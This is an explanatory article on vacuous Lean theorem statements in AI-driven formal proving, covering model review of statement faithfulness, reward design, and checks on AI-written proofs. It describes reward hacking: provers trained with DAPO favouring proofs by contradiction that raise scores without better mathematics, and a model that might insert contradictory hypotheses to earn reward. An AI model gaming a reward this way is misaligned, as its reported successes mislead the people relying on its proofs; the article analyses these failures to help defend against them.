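Mei and Douglas asked the simpler question of whether a statement was faithful, and got better results with the newer GPT-5.5. On 471 statements from their own library, the model caught 261 of the 289 incorrect ones and wrongly flagged 32 of the 182 correct ones. Adding back-translation, numerical tests and the vacuity check raised the number caught to 284 and the number of false alarms to 82. An author who has time to review that many false alarms may prefer to use the added checks.

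Language-model review is therefore most useful for finding mismatches between a formal statement and its source, which mechanical tests can't detect. If False has been proved from the premises, there is no need for a model to confirm the contradiction. A model's approval also shouldn't replace a witness showing that the premises can be satisfied.

### What training on vacuous statements rewards

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) kept statements with a success rate between 1/8 and 1/2, so its difficulty filter, like DeepSeek's, can let vacuous statements through.

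Vacuous statements can have a strong effect on training. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* used DAPO, an algorithm that compares attempts at the same statement, and made 24 attempts at each. If an accepted proof earns 1 and a failure 0, and only three attempts succeed, all by finding a contradiction, then training favors those three over the 21 that failed.

1. The average reward is 3/24, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is about 0.33.
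2. DAPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation.
3. Each proof by contradiction gets about +2.6, so training makes similar proofs more likely.
4. Each of the other 21 attempts gets about −0.4, even if it made progress toward the intended theorem.

A model trained this way could learn to check the hypotheses for contradictions first. This is useful in an audit, but in training it raises the model's score without improving its mathematics.

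The team can run the refutation test on every statement before training, as DeepSeek did in 2024, and the goal-independence test on every accepted proof during training. The second test needs no extra output from the model and at most doubles the number of Lean checks.

Asking a model whether each statement is correct is not enough to catch vacuous ones. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) instructs a model to try to prove the statement, look for counterexamples and consider Lean's default values. This is a good way to find false statements, but a vacuous statement is true, so it has no counterexample.

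### A separate verdict for contradictory hypotheses

Instead of discarding contradictory statements, a team could let the prover report them. The instructions for the prover *h1* already allow it to prove a theorem or to disprove it under the name `<name>.disproof`. A third option could look like this:

```
theorem t (x : ℤ) (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : x > 0) :
    x = 7 := by omega

theorem t.contradictory (x : ℤ)
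    (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : x > 0) :
    False := by omega
```

The training software should write the second statement itself, because a model could otherwise add a contradictory hypothesis and then report it. Lean checks the proof, so the model can't earn the reward with a false report.

Reporting that a theorem's premises are contradictory must earn at least as much reward as an ordinary proof. A model that can prove `t.contradictory` can also prove `t` by explosion, so it has no reason to report the problem if proving `t` earns a higher reward. Theorems whose intended conclusion is False need an exemption.

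Some systems for reasoning about ordinary text come close to this. Sequent-Prover, the family of models that works with the solver Z3, includes contradictory premises among its four possible verdicts. *VeriLogic* (2026) trains a model with two Lean targets, a claim and its negation, and the answers "true", "false" and "unknown". If both targets had proofs, the premises would be contradictory, so adding a fourth answer for that case would only require the system to always try to prove both.

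*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) proposes rewarding a model for detecting a contradiction and stopping. Its small Lean demonstration gives a reward of −1 to a model that instead declares the claim in question true. This penalty is stricter than necessary, because some claims follow from premises that are not involved in the contradiction.

The verdict should apply only to the original theorem, since valid proofs often reach intermediate goals with contradictory hypotheses.

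### Buzzard's questions for AI-written proofs

In a November 2026 post on Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

A mistranslation with contradictory hypotheses fails the first question. But a faithful translation of a contradictory source passes all four, so a reader should also ask whether the hypotheses can all be true at once.

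The first question can be quick to settle. Buzzard reports that the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems released by OpenAI doesn't even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4.

It can also be very slow. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needed over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow noted that a lemma from a new preprint is harder to judge than a famous conjecture, because an average referee can't easily tell whether the Lean version matches the original.

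Compiling a proof may require a large computer. Buzzard ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Rechecking with other kernels often takes much less computing power. According to de Moura, the kernel con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

When Artificial Wasteland applied the four questions to its 26 files, six kernels accepted every file. Comparing the files' statements with the website's text revealed more, and led to corrections of 13 claims that went beyond what the files prove.

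If a reader finds neither a contradiction in the premises nor a witness that satisfies them, the theorem can still be useful as a conditional result. *KAPPA* (2026), which checks proofs in statistics papers, turns results that a paper cites without proof into hypotheses and labels the theorem conditional. The label stays even after a person has checked those hypotheses. An unconditional verdict also requires the Lean proof to follow the paper's own argument, which would rule out a proof that relies on an accidental contradiction.

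Lecture notes from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, give an example of results that need such a label. The results depend on a type class for which nobody has constructed an instance, so the notes call them sound but possibly vacuous.

### When a proof is evidence that the statement is right

The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The meaning of the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

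This reasoning works for mistakes that would make the theorem false. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the list would probably be missing that group, and no proof could exist. Even a contradictory definition would prevent a proof here, because no group would satisfy it and the list would again be incomplete.

A contradictory definition among the hypotheses has the opposite effect. If no group could satisfy the definition of "finite simple group", the theorem would be easy to prove whatever the list contained.

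Fermat's Last Theorem shows both cases. Buzzard gives a Lean version that forgets to exclude zero. It is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody can prove it. Suppose someone tries to repair it by adding a hypothesis that all natural numbers are positive:

```
theorem flt (pos : ∀ m : ℕ, 0 < m)
    (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : n ≥ 3) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n :=
  absurd (pos 0) (Nat.lt_irrefl 0)
```

The hypothesis fails at m = 0, and the theorem now has a one-line proof.

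A proof can even make it more likely that a statement is vacuous. Suppose a reader initially gives a statement a 90% chance of being correct, an 8% chance of being false and a 2% chance of being vacuous. A prover has a 10% chance of proving the statement if it is correct, because that proof is hard, an 80% chance if it is vacuous, and no chance if it is false.

The chance that the statement is correct and the prover succeeds is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that it is vacuous and the prover succeeds is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. A success therefore raises the probability of vacuity from 2% to 0.016/0.106, or about 15%. Although the proof rules out a false statement, the probability that the statement is correct falls from 90% to about 85%.

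The proof itself can change this estimate. A vacuous theorem is much more likely to have a short proof than a long one that follows the known argument and needs its difficult steps.

A reader can show that the hypotheses of the classification of finite simple groups are satisfiable by applying the theorem to one example, such as the cyclic group of order 5. A separate test should check that the theorem's list of groups isn't too broad, for example by proving that no group of order 6 is on it. If every group were on the list, the theorem would be trivial even with satisfiable hypotheses.
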